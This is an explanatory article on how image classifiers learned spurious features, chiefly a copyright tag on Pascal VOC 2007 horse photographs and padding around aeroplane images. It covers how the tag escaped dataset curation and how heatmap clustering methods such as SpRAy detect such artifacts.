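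Researchers also give different accounts of what happened to the rest of the heatmap. Bach and colleagues write that removing the tag "completely changes" it, while Lapuschkin and colleagues write that only the relevance in the corner disappeared. The difference may come from how the heatmaps were drawn. If all values are divided by the largest one before colouring, as in the original LRP paper, removing the brightest area makes everything else look brighter, even when the underlying values are the same. Those values probably did change slightly, though, because the Fisher vector classifier scales each vector to a standard length, so removing some of the descriptors affects the size of all its entries.

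### Recall with and without the tag

To get evidence about the whole class, Lapuschkin and colleagues split the test set's horse photographs into those with the tag and those without. They then compared each classifier's recall, the share of photographs in which it detected the horse, between the two groups. The Fisher vector classifier's recall was considerably higher on the tagged photographs, while the tag made little difference for the deep network.

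This comparison covers every horse photograph in the test set, but it does not isolate the tag's effect. The tagged pictures come from one source, so they may also be similar in setting, lighting or the horse's pose, which could make them easier to classify and raise recall. The deep network is a partial control, because pictures that are easy for every classifier should have raised its recall too. However, the two classifiers rely on different features, so a riding arena might help one and not the other.

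The same experiment shows how such comparisons can mislead. Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped the photographs by brightness, the size of the horse, the shape of its bounding box and the presence of hurdles. Both classifiers did better on photographs with hurdles, but the researchers concluded that the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdle itself, while the deep network benefited from the horse's pose. Photographers often take a jumping horse from the front, which gives it a tall, narrow box, and the deep network detected every horse in the group with the tallest boxes. Its heatmaps for these pictures marked the horse and the rider's knees but not the hurdle.

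That conclusion about hurdles has less support than the one about the tag. The researchers describe no test in which they edited a hurdle out of a picture, so they relied on the heatmaps to decide between the two explanations. Kohlbrenner and colleagues later showed that the alpha-beta rule, which the researchers used for the deep network, tends to highlight the same prominent objects regardless of the class being explained. A dark hurdle in such a heatmap is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

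The edits changed only the text and were made to just a few pictures. The recall comparison and the average heatmap cover far more pictures, but their results could have other explanations. Together, these findings are strong evidence that the Fisher vector classifier used the tag throughout the horse class, not just in the examples the researchers chose to publish.

### Why the deep network ignored the tag

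Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the difference between the classifiers to several causes, including the Fisher vector classifier's separate weights for each region and the small, unvaried 2007 training set. That set has only 287 horse photographs, so a feature that appears in a fifth of them and hardly anywhere else is a very reliable sign of a horse.

The deep network, by contrast, had already learned its filters from ImageNet. The researchers believed that these filters responded to the animals rather than to the oddities of Pascal VOC, and that training on Pascal photographs therefore mainly connected them to new labels.

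Bach and colleagues had emphasized depth more. They argued that a shallow classifier uses context to make up for its simple features. They also reported that, of three networks trained on ImageNet, GoogleNet used the least context. It was deeper and more accurate than the reference network behind their Pascal classifier. This comparison avoids the problem of different training photographs but does not isolate depth, because the networks also used different types of layer, as the researchers acknowledge.

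None of these explanations accounts for the two classifiers having been trained on different Pascal photographs. If the tag is rare in the 2012 edition, the network had little chance to learn it, and the fact that it ignores the tag is weak evidence about the effect of depth or ImageNet. Some evidence suggests that the horse photographs did change between editions. *Do We Need More Training Data?* (2015) compared labelled attributes of the horses in different collections and found that those from 2007 and 2010 "vary significantly", while a newly collected set matched 2010 fairly well. Those attributes describe only the horses inside their bounding boxes, so the finding does not show how common the tag was in later years, but it does make it risky to assume that the two training sets were interchangeable.

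Image size may also have mattered. The Fisher vector classifier works on photographs up to 480 pixels a side, but the researchers shrank them to 256 pixels for the deep network. Small print 12 pixels high at the larger size would be about 6 pixels high at the smaller. Bach and colleagues give the same reason for why the deep network made little use of the texture of sheep's wool.

The obvious test would have been to train the deep network on the 2007 photographs and repeat the edits. If it still ignored the tag, the explanations based on ImageNet and depth would be much stronger. ImageNet training may not protect a network from artifacts in general, since the same deep network learned one from the padding around aeroplane photographs.

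### How many points the tag was worth

The horse AP of 80.45 includes whatever the classifier gained from the tag. Removing the tag from every horse photograph in the test set and recomputing AP would measure that gain, but neither Bach and colleagues nor Lapuschkin and colleagues report this figure. The 2016 paper says only that the classifier's performance "will be considerably reduced" without the tag.

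Simple arithmetic gives a rough upper limit on the tag's effect. In its basic form, AP averages the precision at each horse photograph's rank. If a fifth of the 274 horse photographs in the test set have the tag, those 55 or so can contribute at most 55/274, or 20 points. If removing the tag sent them all to the bottom of the ranking, AP would lose those 20 points and perhaps a few more, because the other horses would have fewer correct images above them. The score would fall from about 80 to about 60, roughly 20 points behind the deep network, which is about the same gap as on cats.

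The real loss is probably smaller, because some of the tagged photographs presumably also show hurdles, riders or other features that the classifier recognises, and these could keep them high in the ranking. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe computing AP separately for tagged and untagged horses, each against all the photographs without horses. This measures how well the classifier ranks horse pictures that never had the tag, but not where the tagged ones would rank without it.

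A Fisher vector classifier retrained on photographs without the tag would have to use other evidence, and might recover much of the lost score from hurdles and riders. Its AP would then be nearly as high as before, although it might be little better at recognizing the horses themselves.

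## Why accuracy scores and human inspection missed the tag

The tag got past a collection procedure designed to avoid bias, a team of annotators who looked at every photograph and a competition with 17 classification entries. The organisers, Everingham and colleagues, wrote in 2009 that many of the horse pictures came from one photographer at one riding event, and that this might explain some good results on horses. But they did not mention any text on those pictures.

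### How the organisers gathered the photographs

The organisers wanted a dataset without systematic bias, such as a preference for centred or well-lit objects. The 2006 edition had included pictures that Microsoft researchers took to show particular objects, so the objects tended to be large, bright and in the middle. For 2007 the organisers used only Flickr, reasoning that people who post personal photographs there are not thinking about object recognition. They also let a program choose the pictures so that no researcher could favour some over others.

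The program had a list of search words for each class. The 22 words for horses included "horse", "foal", "dressage", "steeplechase" and "farrier". The program picked a word at random, asked Flickr for up to 100,000 matching photographs, downloaded one of them at random and picked another word. It collected 500,000 photographs in this way. The organisers did not limit how many photographs could come from one photographer.

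This procedure guards against a researcher's preferences, but one prolific photographer could still supply a large part of a class. The program was as likely to pick a rare search word as a common one, so each picture matching a rare word was much more likely to be collected. As an invented example, suppose "horse" had 100,000 matches and "dressage" had 1,000, half of them by one person. About half of the "dressage" pictures collected would then be that person's. The organisers do not report which words produced which horse pictures.

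The organisers did find one bias in the collection, an unusually large number of Christmas trees and winter scenes. Flickr listed recent photographs first, and the program ran in January. For 2008 they added a random date to each search. They had also removed near-duplicates from the 2007 collection, meaning copies of a picture that differ only in compression, slight colour changes or small covered areas. Photographs of two different horses above the same line of text are not near-duplicates, so this step would have kept both.

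### What the annotators looked for

The annotators worked together in one session at the University of Leeds. They considered 44,269 photographs and kept 9,963. They recorded each object's class, bounding box and viewpoint (the side facing the camera), and whether part of it was missing from view. An organiser then checked every annotation and marked the objects that were especially hard to recognise. When Everingham and colleagues wrote their paper, users had reported only one error in the dataset, a wrong viewpoint.

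Annotators had written guidelines on how to treat mud, mirrors and objects hidden behind others, and were instructed to reject collages and badly blurred pictures. The organisers' summary of the guidelines includes nothing about text printed over a photograph. A sharp horse photograph with a copyright line was acceptable under these rules, and the annotation format had no field for recording the line.

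Samek and Müller assume that nobody had systematically checked the thousands of images for such artifacts, and add that someone who did might easily have missed them. Lapuschkin and colleagues similarly write that people typically never look through the whole dataset. Both conjectures are plausible, but neither paper tests them. The annotation record also complicates them, because people looked at every photograph at least twice, although they were looking for objects.

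Each annotator would also have seen few tagged pictures. Everingham and Winn thank ten annotators. If the ten shared the work equally, each considered about 4,400 photographs, of which about 11, or one in 400, were tagged horses. They would have seen the tag while drawing a box around something else in the picture.

A researcher interested only in horses didn't have to search the whole dataset. The development kit listed the images for each class, so a short script could have displayed the 287 horse photographs in the training half, about 57 of which had the tag. The size of the dataset therefore doesn't explain why nobody reported the tag after looking at those photographs. A likelier reason is that people who look at a picture of a horse pay attention to the horse, though this is also a conjecture.

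### What the organisers noticed about the horses

The organisers' remark about the single photographer comes from their analysis of the 2007 detection results. They suggest that the good scores on horses may reflect "unwanted regularities in the dataset", since it contains many pictures from one gymkhana, a local riding competition. They expected the random dates in the 2008 searches to reduce the problem. Random dates would limit the number of pictures from any one event, but they would not exclude a photographer who posted pictures with the same copyright line all year.

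They also had some evidence that the horse pictures were unusual. Entrants had trained their detectors on 2007 photographs and had also run them on the 2006 test photographs. The table gives the AP in percent for the eight classes covered by both the French institute IRISA's entry and a joint entry from two Chicago research groups.

| Class | IRISA, 2007 test | IRISA, 2006 test | Chicago, 2007 test | Chicago, 2006 test |
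|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 28.9 | 18.3 | 18.2 | 17.3 |
| Cow | 11.9 | 20.9 | 14.0 | 21.2 |
| Sheep | 17.5 | 26.2 | 14.3 | 22.1 |
| Cat | 2.6 | 9.4 | 9.8 | 10.3 |
| Person | 22.1 | 21.1 | 21.3 | 26.2 |
| Bicycle | 28.1 | 35.2 | 36.9 | 56.2 |
| Motorbike | 22.7 | 33.3 | 27.6 | 43.9 |
| Car | 31.8 | 48.2 | 34.6 | 55.5 |

Horses were the only class on which both detectors did worse on the 2006 photographs, which were easier for them in most classes. This does not mean that the detectors used the tag, because they examined one rectangular window at a time, and text in a far corner would usually have had no effect on the window around the horse. The IRISA entry also had a separate detector for people on horseback, which would have benefited from many similar pictures of riders.

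The gymkhana pictures may be the tagged ones, since Lapuschkin and colleagues also traced the tagged images to a single source. But this is a guess, because the organisers' remark is about the photographer and the event, not any text in the images.

Samek and Müller write that neither organisers nor participants noticed the tag for many years, which appears to be true of the text itself. But the organisers had published a warning about a cluster of horse pictures and its likely effect on scores six years before Bach and colleagues reported the tag.

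### Why the test rewarded the tag

Because the training and test images came from the same collection, the tag was as useful in the test as in training. The organisers stopped entrants from tuning their programs to the test by keeping its labels secret during the competition, but a classifier could still learn the tag from the training images alone. A larger test set from the same collection would have given a more precise estimate of the same inflated score.

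Suppose a test set has 5,000 photographs, 250 of which contain a horse, and the tag appears in 50 of the horse photographs and nowhere else. A detector that responds only to the tag ranks those 50 first and orders the other 4,950 at random. The remaining 200 horse photographs are then spread evenly through the rest of the ranking, about one in every 25.

| Recall level | Horses found | Photographs ranked so far | Precision |
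|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1 and 0.2 | up to 50 | up to 50 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 75 | 669 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 1,288 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 1,906 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 150 | 2,525 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 175 | 3,144 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 3,763 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 225 | 4,381 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 250 | 5,000 | 0.05 |

Before rounding, the eight values below 1.00 add up to 0.525, so the eleven-point AP is (3 + 0.525) / 11, or about 0.32. A program that ordered all 5,000 photographs at random would get about 0.05. The detector scores more than six times as high as chance without being able to recognise a horse. If the 250 horses came from another source and had no tags, the detector's score would also be about 0.05, but testing on a single set cannot reveal that difference.

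Looking at the classifier's mistakes would not have helped much either. Everingham and colleagues tried to find out what the 2007 classifiers had learned. They used five of the entries to rank the test photographs, then examined the highest- and lowest-ranked ones. For bicycles, the five highest-ranked photographs without a bicycle all showed birds on branches, apparently because thin branches resemble bicycle tubes and spokes. For people, the highest-ranked photographs without a person included some of motorbikes, and 68.9% of the photographs with motorbikes also contain people.

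These mistakes were informative because the programs had responded to a misleading feature in pictures that did not contain the object. A tag that appears only on horse pictures never causes such a mistake in the test. The organisers published their rankings for cars, cats, bicycles, chairs and people, but not for horses. If they had included horses, the top-ranked pictures might all have been tagged, but a viewer would have seen only correct answers.

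The horse scores already stood out in the 2007 competition. The best classification entry reached an AP of 77.5 on horses, while the best scores on the other five animals ranged from 42.6 to 58.8. An early Fisher vector entry from Xerox scored 75.7 on horses. Samek and Müller describe the classifier that used the tag as the competition's winning method, but the Xerox entry came third in 17 of the 20 classes and first in only one. Trains and cars scored as well as horses, so a high score alone was not suspicious, and nobody has shown whether the 2007 entries used the tag.

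### Studies that came close

Researchers had worried about this kind of problem before the 2007 edition. In *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition*, Ponce, Berg and colleagues, including three of the Pascal VOC organisers, asked whether programs recognised the object or its background. They reported that the first competition, in 2005, had used two test sets, one from the same sources as the training pictures and one from new sources such as Google's image search and local photographs. Performance was clearly worse on the second set.

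They also summarised experiments by Zhang and colleagues on the 2005 pictures, which used the annotated object regions to separate local features on the object from those on the background. A classifier given only the background features could often identify the object when the test pictures came from the same sources as the training pictures. It did much worse on the test set from new sources, where it was close to chance on bicycles. When the researchers trained a classifier on complete pictures and tested it on objects with backgrounds shuffled between pictures, its performance fell drastically.

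A background-only test on the 2007 horses would probably have produced a high score, but the researchers might not have found that alarming, because fences, grass and riding arenas in the background could also explain it.

Ponce and colleagues used another check from this period, averaging all the pictures in a class to look for uniformity. In Caltech 101, an older collection, the pictures were so alike that the average often showed a recognisable object. The averages for the 2006 Pascal VOC classes were nearly featureless, which the researchers took as a sign of variety. This check could easily have missed a tag. If a fifth of the pictures have the tag, the average keeps only a fifth of its contrast, and resizing upright and wide pictures to a common shape moves the letters to different places.

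The 2007 competition had only one official test set, but the organisers nearly repeated the 2005 experiment by asking entrants to run their classifiers and detectors on the 2006 test photographs too. All nine classification methods did worse on the 2006 photographs, with median AP falling by 5.0 to 12.7 points. Everingham and colleagues considered whether the classifiers had adapted to "peculiarities" of the 2007 photographs, but they published only the median over the ten classes that the two editions shared. A median can hide a large drop in one class, so readers cannot tell how the classifiers did on horses, although the entrants' results could have shown it.

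In 2011 Torralba and Efros made dataset bias a prominent topic by training classifiers on one dataset and testing them on others, including Pascal VOC. Their detailed comparisons covered cars and people, so they could not have exposed a fault specific to horses. Participants in the Pascal VOC workshops speculated about how much their classifiers relied on context, and Bach and colleagues cite slides from the 2010 workshop. But these discussions were more likely to make people think of roads, water and sky than of a copyright tag.

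Several researchers had visualised what classifiers relied on before Bach and colleagues did. In 2012, Uijlings and colleagues studied which parts of Pascal VOC images supported a classification, and Liu and Wang published a method for finding the regions critical to a decision. Both studies used relatives of the Fisher vector classifier that could in principle have learned the tag. Bach and colleagues describe both methods as tied to particular classifier designs and do not mention a tagged horse in either study. The claim that no earlier visualisation had revealed the tag therefore rests mainly on the account of the team that reported it.

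Two later visualisations were unlikely to reveal the tag. Oquab and colleagues mapped a deep network's scores in 2014, but they had trained the network on patches labelled with the help of the bounding boxes, so a patch that contained only corner text would have counted as background. The original LRP paper, from July 2015, presented heatmaps for classifiers of the older type, but it used the 2009 edition of Pascal VOC. The organisers had started a new collection of images in 2008, so the paper's examples probably did not include the tagged pictures.

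### Checks that needed no heatmap

The simplest check would have been to count photographers. According to Everingham and Winn, each annotation file has a source entry with information such as the website and the owner, which the organisers hid until the competition ended. Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues provide the full data in *PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007) Complete Dataset*, whose archives are dated 6 November 2007. For example, the annotation file for image 000005 gives the photograph's Flickr number and the owner's account name, with a question mark in place of a real name.

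Anyone with these files could have counted the accounts behind the 561 horse photographs. If the tagged pictures all came from one account, that account would have appeared about 110 times. If they came from several, the pattern would have been weaker but probably still visible. Displaying the largest account's pictures side by side would have made the repeated text hard to miss. This check became harder with later data. The 2012 release includes at least one photograph from 2007, so the editions overlap slightly, although the organisers describe them as separate collections. The 2012 file for that photograph lists only Flickr and not the owner.

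The organisers could also have used the owner names to make the test fairer, by putting all the pictures from each account into the same half of the dataset. The tagged pictures would then have been only in the training half or only in the test half, so a classifier could not have both learned the tag and benefited from it in the test. Comparing the horse score with the one from the original division would have shown how much the original score depended on the two halves sharing a source.

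Testing the classifier on horse photographs from another source would have given similar evidence without requiring the owner names, and the 2006 photographs were already available. Any drop in the horse score would have needed comparison with the drops for other classes, since scores tend to fall on any new collection. The drop also wouldn't have identified the cause, because the classifier might do worse without the tag, the hurdles or the particular style of riding.

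A researcher could have located the cause by masking the bottom tenth of every test picture, removing all the descriptors there, and recomputing the AP for each class. In the example above, the tag detector's score would have fallen from 0.32 to 0.05. A real classifier's score would drop less, and its score for boats might drop too, because the mask would remove some of the water. Someone would then have had to look at the bottom of the horse pictures to find the tag.

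For a Fisher vector classifier, even masking was unnecessary. Its score is a sum over the eight regions of the picture, so a researcher could have split it up directly:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{r=1}^{8} w_r \cdot \Phi_r(x)$$

Here $\Phi_r(x)$ is the part of the normalised vector from region $r$, and $w_r$ contains that part's weights. Averaging each of the eight terms over the horse photographs would show how much the bottom strip and the bottom-left quarter contributed. This is the first step of LRP, without the later steps that lead back to the pixels. The result is much coarser than a heatmap but needs only numbers the classifier already computes.

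Counting owners would have been the most direct of these checks, because it leads to a particular set of pictures, and it would have required the least guesswork about what a classifier might be using. The organisers already knew that one photographer had supplied many of the horses, and they could have used the files they released to find the rest of that photographer's pictures.

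## Clustering heatmaps to examine a whole dataset

Bach and colleagues found the tag after looking closely at the heatmap of one tagged horse photograph. Finding such a photograph by reading heatmaps one at a time takes some luck. About a fifth of the horse images have the tag, so ten randomly chosen horse heatmaps would include at least one tagged image 89% of the time. If an artifact appeared in only 2% of a class, ten heatmaps would include it 18% of the time, and a reader would need about 150 for a 95% chance of seeing it. The reader would also have to recognise the artifact and repeat the search for every class.

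Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to reduce this work. SpRAy sorts the heatmaps of a class into groups with similar patterns, so a person can look at a few examples from each group. The groups can separate classifier strategies that an average heatmap of the class would blend together.

### How SpRAy groups heatmaps

The analysis starts with an LRP heatmap for every image in a class. The heatmaps differ in size and shape, so the program divides each one into a 20 by 20 grid and adds up the relevance in each cell, producing a list of 400 numbers. For a photograph of 480 by 360 pixels, each cell covers 24 by 18 pixels, which is coarse but enough to distinguish a corner from the centre.

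The program then links each heatmap to the *k* others whose lists are most similar. Lapuschkin and colleagues set *k* to the logarithm of the number of images, which is about 6 for the 274 horse photographs in the test set. Let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if either of heatmaps $i$ and $j$ is among the other's nearest neighbours, and 0 if not. These values form a matrix $W$. A second matrix, $D$, has the number of links of each heatmap on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Their difference is the graph Laplacian:

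$$L = D - W$$

For any list of values $v$ that assigns one number to each heatmap, the Laplacian has the property

$$v^{\top} L\, v = \sum_{\text{links } i\text{–}j} (v_i - v_j)^2$$

The sum is zero only if any two linked heatmaps have the same value. If all the heatmaps are connected, directly or through other heatmaps, they must all share one value. If they form two groups with no links between them, each group can have its own value. The number of independent solutions, which is the number of zero eigenvalues of $L$, therefore equals the number of separate groups.

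Suppose a class has five heatmaps. Heatmaps 1, 2 and 3 have their relevance on the horse and are all linked to one another. Heatmaps 4 and 5 have theirs in the bottom-left corner and are linked only to each other. The Laplacian is

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & -1 & 0 & 0\\ -1 & 2 & -1 & 0 & 0\\ -1 & -1 & 2 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & -1\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, with one zero for each group. The eigenvectors for the two zeros are (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). Each heatmap takes one coordinate from each eigenvector, so the first three heatmaps are at (1, 0) and the last two are at (0, 1). Any simple clustering method can separate those points.

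Real heatmaps rarely divide so cleanly. Adding a single link between heatmaps 3 and 4 changes the eigenvalues as follows.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate groups | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| One link between the groups | 0 | 0.52 | 2.31 | 3 | 4.17 |

Only one eigenvalue is now zero, because the graph is in one piece. But the largest jump, called the eigengap, still comes after the second eigenvalue, which suggests two weakly connected groups. As the groups overlap more, the eigengap shrinks until it no longer indicates how many groups there are.

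Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised Laplacian, which makes the eigenvalues comparable between classes with different numbers of images. They also plotted each heatmap as a point on a two-dimensional map using t-SNE, which places similar items close together. This map is optional, but it later proved very important in practice.

### Four strategies for recognising horses

For the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps, the eigenvalues jumped after the third and again after the fourth. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined four clusters and identified a strategy in each:

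- a horse, usually with a rider
- the tag in upright photographs
- the tag in wide photographs
- hurdles and other equipment from riding competitions

The tag probably produced two clusters because the grid has the same shape for every photograph. A line of text takes up a larger share of the width of a portrait photograph than of a landscape one, so the tag covers different grid cells in the two orientations.

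The team also ranked all 20 classes by their second eigenvalue, since a low value suggests that a class contains separate groups. On the Fisher vector heatmaps, horses ranked first and boats second, with a noticeable gap before cars in third. A researcher using this ranking would have examined the horses first, even without knowing about the tag.

The same team had reported the tag more than three years before the paper appeared, so this was not a blind test. However, they used settings recommended in a standard tutorial on spectral clustering and got similar results with grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 cells, which makes it less likely that they tuned the method until the tag emerged. They describe the tag clusters through examples and do not report how many of the tagged photographs ended up in them, so readers cannot tell how completely the method separated those photographs from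 the rest.

Clustering the photographs themselves did not reveal the tag. Horses ranked fourth on this measure, but the largest jump came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single connected group. The program arranged the pictures by the layout and colours of the scene. The tag's few letters barely affect the overall similarity of two photographs, but they can account for most of the relevance in the heatmaps. The deep network's horse heatmaps ranked sixth and also formed one group.

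Lapuschkin and colleagues compared SpRAy with a method from a 2018 study by Rajalingham and colleagues, which looked for differences in how well humans, monkeys and deep networks recognised each kind of object. When they applied the older method to the two Pascal VOC classifiers, it picked out birds, dogs and sheep, the classes where the classifiers' scores differed most. It did not pick out horses, because the two classifiers scored almost equally on them.

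### The padding around aeroplane photographs

SpRAy recovered the copyright tag, which was already a known artifact. It also revealed something new, that the deep network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly from the padding Lapuschkin and colleagues had added to the photographs. They report that they had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

The network accepts only square images, so the researchers padded each shrunken photograph to 256 by 256 pixels by repeating its edge pixels. If they split the padding evenly, the central 227-by-227 crop of a 4:3 landscape photograph would keep a strip of about 17 pixels of padding above and below the picture. Photographs of aeroplanes in flight usually have plain sky at the edges, so their strips are smooth and blue, while street scenes and living rooms produce streaks.

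Aeroplanes ranked third among the network's classes, with unusually large gaps between several of the smallest eigenvalues. On the t-SNE map, a small cluster of aeroplane heatmaps stood apart. These heatmaps showed relevance along the top and bottom borders of the images.

To check whether the padding affected the score, the team filled or removed it in five other ways and compared the results with the original method. The table gives the average effect on the aeroplane score for photographs of aeroplanes.

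| Treatment | Effect on the aeroplane score |
|---|---|
| Sky-blue padding | Small fall |
| Cropping to a square, with no padding | Larger fall than with sky blue |
| Mirroring the picture at its edges | Fall |
| One random colour per image | Much larger fall than with sky blue |
| Random noise | Largest fall |

Noise is unlike anything in an ordinary photograph, so the largest fall might partly reflect a general disturbance. In photographs without aeroplanes, padding with a suitable plain colour raised the aeroplane score, while noise, mirroring and cropping lowered it. A general disturbance would not cause that rise.

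About 3,800 of these photographs were wide and needed padding above and below, while about 900 were upright and needed it at the sides. Plain padding raised the aeroplane score more in the wide ones, which fits the heatmaps, where the side borders had little relevance. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that people photographing aircraft point the camera upwards, which removes buildings and trees from the bottom of the frame but not necessarily from the sides.

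These tests cover thousands of images, far more than the few edits that confirmed the tag's effect on horses. But they measure average changes in score, not how often the padding decided whether the network reported an aeroplane. The researchers think the network did not rely mainly on the border, because most of the relevance for aeroplanes fell on the aircraft. They warn that the network could still produce many false alarms if someone pointed a camera at an empty sky.

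The Fisher vector classifier's reliance on clear sky in aeroplane photographs was visible on the t-SNE map but much less apparent in the eigenvalues.

### The part a person has to do

The 2019 paper describes SpRAy as summarising a classifier's strategies "without any human interaction". The grouping is automatic, but a person still has to work out what the members of a group have in common and whether it is a fault. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) likewise says of clustering in general that a person must decide whether an outlying cluster reflects valid or spurious behaviour. Hurdles and copyright tags both formed clusters, and the eigenvalues don't distinguish one from the other.

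Several of SpRAy's developers later released software for this work. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (2021) describes three programs: Zennit computes the heatmaps, CoRelAy clusters them, and ViRelAy displays the results for users to explore. Researchers have also used these programs on ImageNet.

A guide in ViRelAy's documentation, *Analyzing Machine Learning Classifiers and Datasets*, goes through the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps step by step. It starts with k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of clusters, but this reveals little. The user instead picks out small groups of points away from the main cloud on the t-SNE map. Hovering over one point shows a horse photograph with nothing obviously wrong. Selecting the whole group shows the pictures side by side, which makes the copyright notices at the bottom easier to spot. Laying the heatmaps over the pictures then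 shows that the positive relevance is on the notices.

According to the guide, there are several such groups, each with its own copyright notice. Lapuschkin and colleagues instead trace all the tagged pictures to one online repository and divide them into upright and wide. Both descriptions may be right, since one repository could hold pictures with different notices. If the notices do differ, the classifier had learned either several patterns of lettering or something they share.

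When a class's heatmaps form one even cloud, the classifier treats most pictures in the class alike, which it would also do if it relied on the same wrong feature in all of them. If every horse photograph had the same tag in the same place, for example, the tag would not produce a separate cluster. The guide therefore goes too far in suggesting that the classifier has a "robust and coherent" strategy for birds because their heatmaps, unlike those for horses, form an even cloud. The Fisher vector classifier scored poorly on birds and relied on background more for them than for most classes.

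Researchers have since applied SpRAy to other kinds of images. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) uses it on brain scans, clustering both the scans and their heatmaps and then averaging the heatmaps in each group. In such studies, it is difficult to tell how much SpRAy missed when nobody knows the right grouping in advance.

### A test with known answers

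In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a test in which they knew the right grouping, in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They were comparing ways to correct classifiers that had learned shortcuts. Most of these methods require labels showing which training images contain the misleading feature, so Delzer and Bender tried to obtain them with SpRAy.

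They used five datasets, each with two classes. They cut every dataset except Follicles to 1,000 images for training and validation, and made two versions of each. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class had one form of the misleading feature and 98% of the other class had the opposite form. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly between the two forms and the other was split 98 to 2. The rarest combinations of class and feature therefore had only ten images.

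Each dataset has four groups, one for every combination of class and misleading feature. The last column gives the share of images that SpRAy assigned correctly, as a range across the four groups.

| Dataset | Intended feature | Misleading feature | Correct labels per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares (synthetic) | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 81.8–100% |
| CelebA Smiling (faces) | Smile | Opacity of an added watermark | Symmetric: 20.0–99.4%; asymmetric: none usable |
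| CelebA Blond (faces) | Blond hair | Gender | None usable |
| Camelyon17 (tissue samples) | Breast cancer metastases | Colour cast of each hospital's images | Symmetric: one class only; asymmetric: 64.5–99.8% |
| Follicles (ovarian tissue) | Stage of growth | Size of the follicle | 63.4–96.5% |

Only on Squares did SpRAy consistently give accurate labels. (The text of the study names the symmetric version of CelebA Smiling as the one without usable labels, but its tables have results for that version and none for the asymmetric one.)

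The watermark result is the most surprising, since SpRAy's original main example was a printed mark. But every face in CelebA Smiling had the watermark, and only its opacity varied, continuously, whereas the Pascal VOC tag was either present or absent and appeared on about 55 test images. In a group of ten images, each heatmap has only nine possible neighbours from its own group. Under the original rule, each heatmap in a class of 500 would link to about six others, so even slight differences within the group would create links to the majority.

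The lowest figure, 20%, comes from the group of people who were not smiling but had a bold watermark. SpRAy put 30 faces in this group, of which 6 belonged there, and the true group had 10. These labels are poor for retraining a classifier, but they would still help a person searching for an unknown artifact, because 6 of 30 pictures would show it instead of 10 of 500.

In two datasets, the clusters followed features that Delzer and Bender had not intended. Some Camelyon17 images had a black bar across part of the picture, and all of those in their sample belonged to one class. The bar stood out more than the colour cast, so the clusters formed around it. In CelebA Blond, the faces often grouped by background colour instead of gender. Although the clustering missed the intended features, a black bar found in only one class is the kind of artifact that SpRAy is meant to expose. Delzer and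 Bender did not pursue either feature further, so it is unclear how much the classifiers relied on them.

Delzer and Bender tried four automatic clustering methods, including k-means, but only DBSCAN ever gave usable labels, and only occasionally. They attribute this to the large differences in group size. They got their best labels by outlining clusters by hand in ViRelAy, after comparing several maps of the same heatmaps. K-means also failed on the horses in ViRelAy's own guide.

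Delzer and Bender's results also depended heavily on which layer of the network they measured relevance in. SpRAy can cluster relevance scores from an intermediate layer instead of the pixels, which may help when two features overlap in the picture. For background brightness, a layer halfway through the network worked better than one near the end, while the other datasets usually needed a late layer. Heatmaps that looked clear to a person did not necessarily cluster well. Delzer and Bender could try settings until the right groups appeared because they knew what they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge would have got the same results.

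Bender helped develop the correction method that performed best in the study, and that method does not need group labels. The researchers therefore have some reason to stress how hard the labels are to obtain, but they measured label accuracy by comparing the labels directly with known answers. The tests used one network design and deliberately small datasets, so they are better evidence about rare features than about SpRAy on a large collection.

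### Artifacts that change position

SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, so it depends on an artifact appearing in roughly the same place across images. Hinns and Martens (2025) discuss this weakness in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*. If a watermark could be in any corner, SpRAy would probably return a separate cluster for each position, splitting a rare mark into several even smaller clusters.

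Their alternative, segment attribution tables, groups relevance by what a region shows. A second program, a segmentation model, divides each picture into named parts such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark". For each part $i$, the method averages the attribution scores $A_p$ of its $Z_i$ pixels:

$$\bar a_i = \frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{p \,\in\, \text{part } i} A_p$$

It then ranks the parts of each picture by this average and combines the ranks over many pictures. The method averages over a small mark alone, so a large background does not hide the mark the way it hid the tag in the outside-inside relevance ratio.

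Hinns and Martens tested this on horses and zebras from ImageNet. They put a watermark with varying text in a random corner of some zebra training images, and trained several networks, each with a different share of marked zebras. They then used a form of LRP to compute heatmaps for test images that all had a watermark. The table gives the watermark's average rank among 12 named parts, where 1 would mean it always had the highest attribution.

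| Zebra training images with a watermark | Average rank of the watermark |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.50 |
| 10% | 9.74 |
| 15% | 4.98 |
| 20% | 3.88 |
| 25% | 2.27 |
| 50% | 1.92 |

The watermark became prominent at 15%, when only the eyes ranked higher, and ranked first from 20% onwards. Accuracy revealed the problem much later. At 25%, accuracy on marked and unmarked test images still differed by only 3.6 percentage points. The difference reached 50 points when every zebra in training had a watermark, because the network then called every unmarked picture a horse. The Pascal VOC tag was on about 20% of the horse images, which is within the range where this method clearly detected the watermark but accuracy barely changed. The exact threshold is less certain because it comes from only one trained network for each share.

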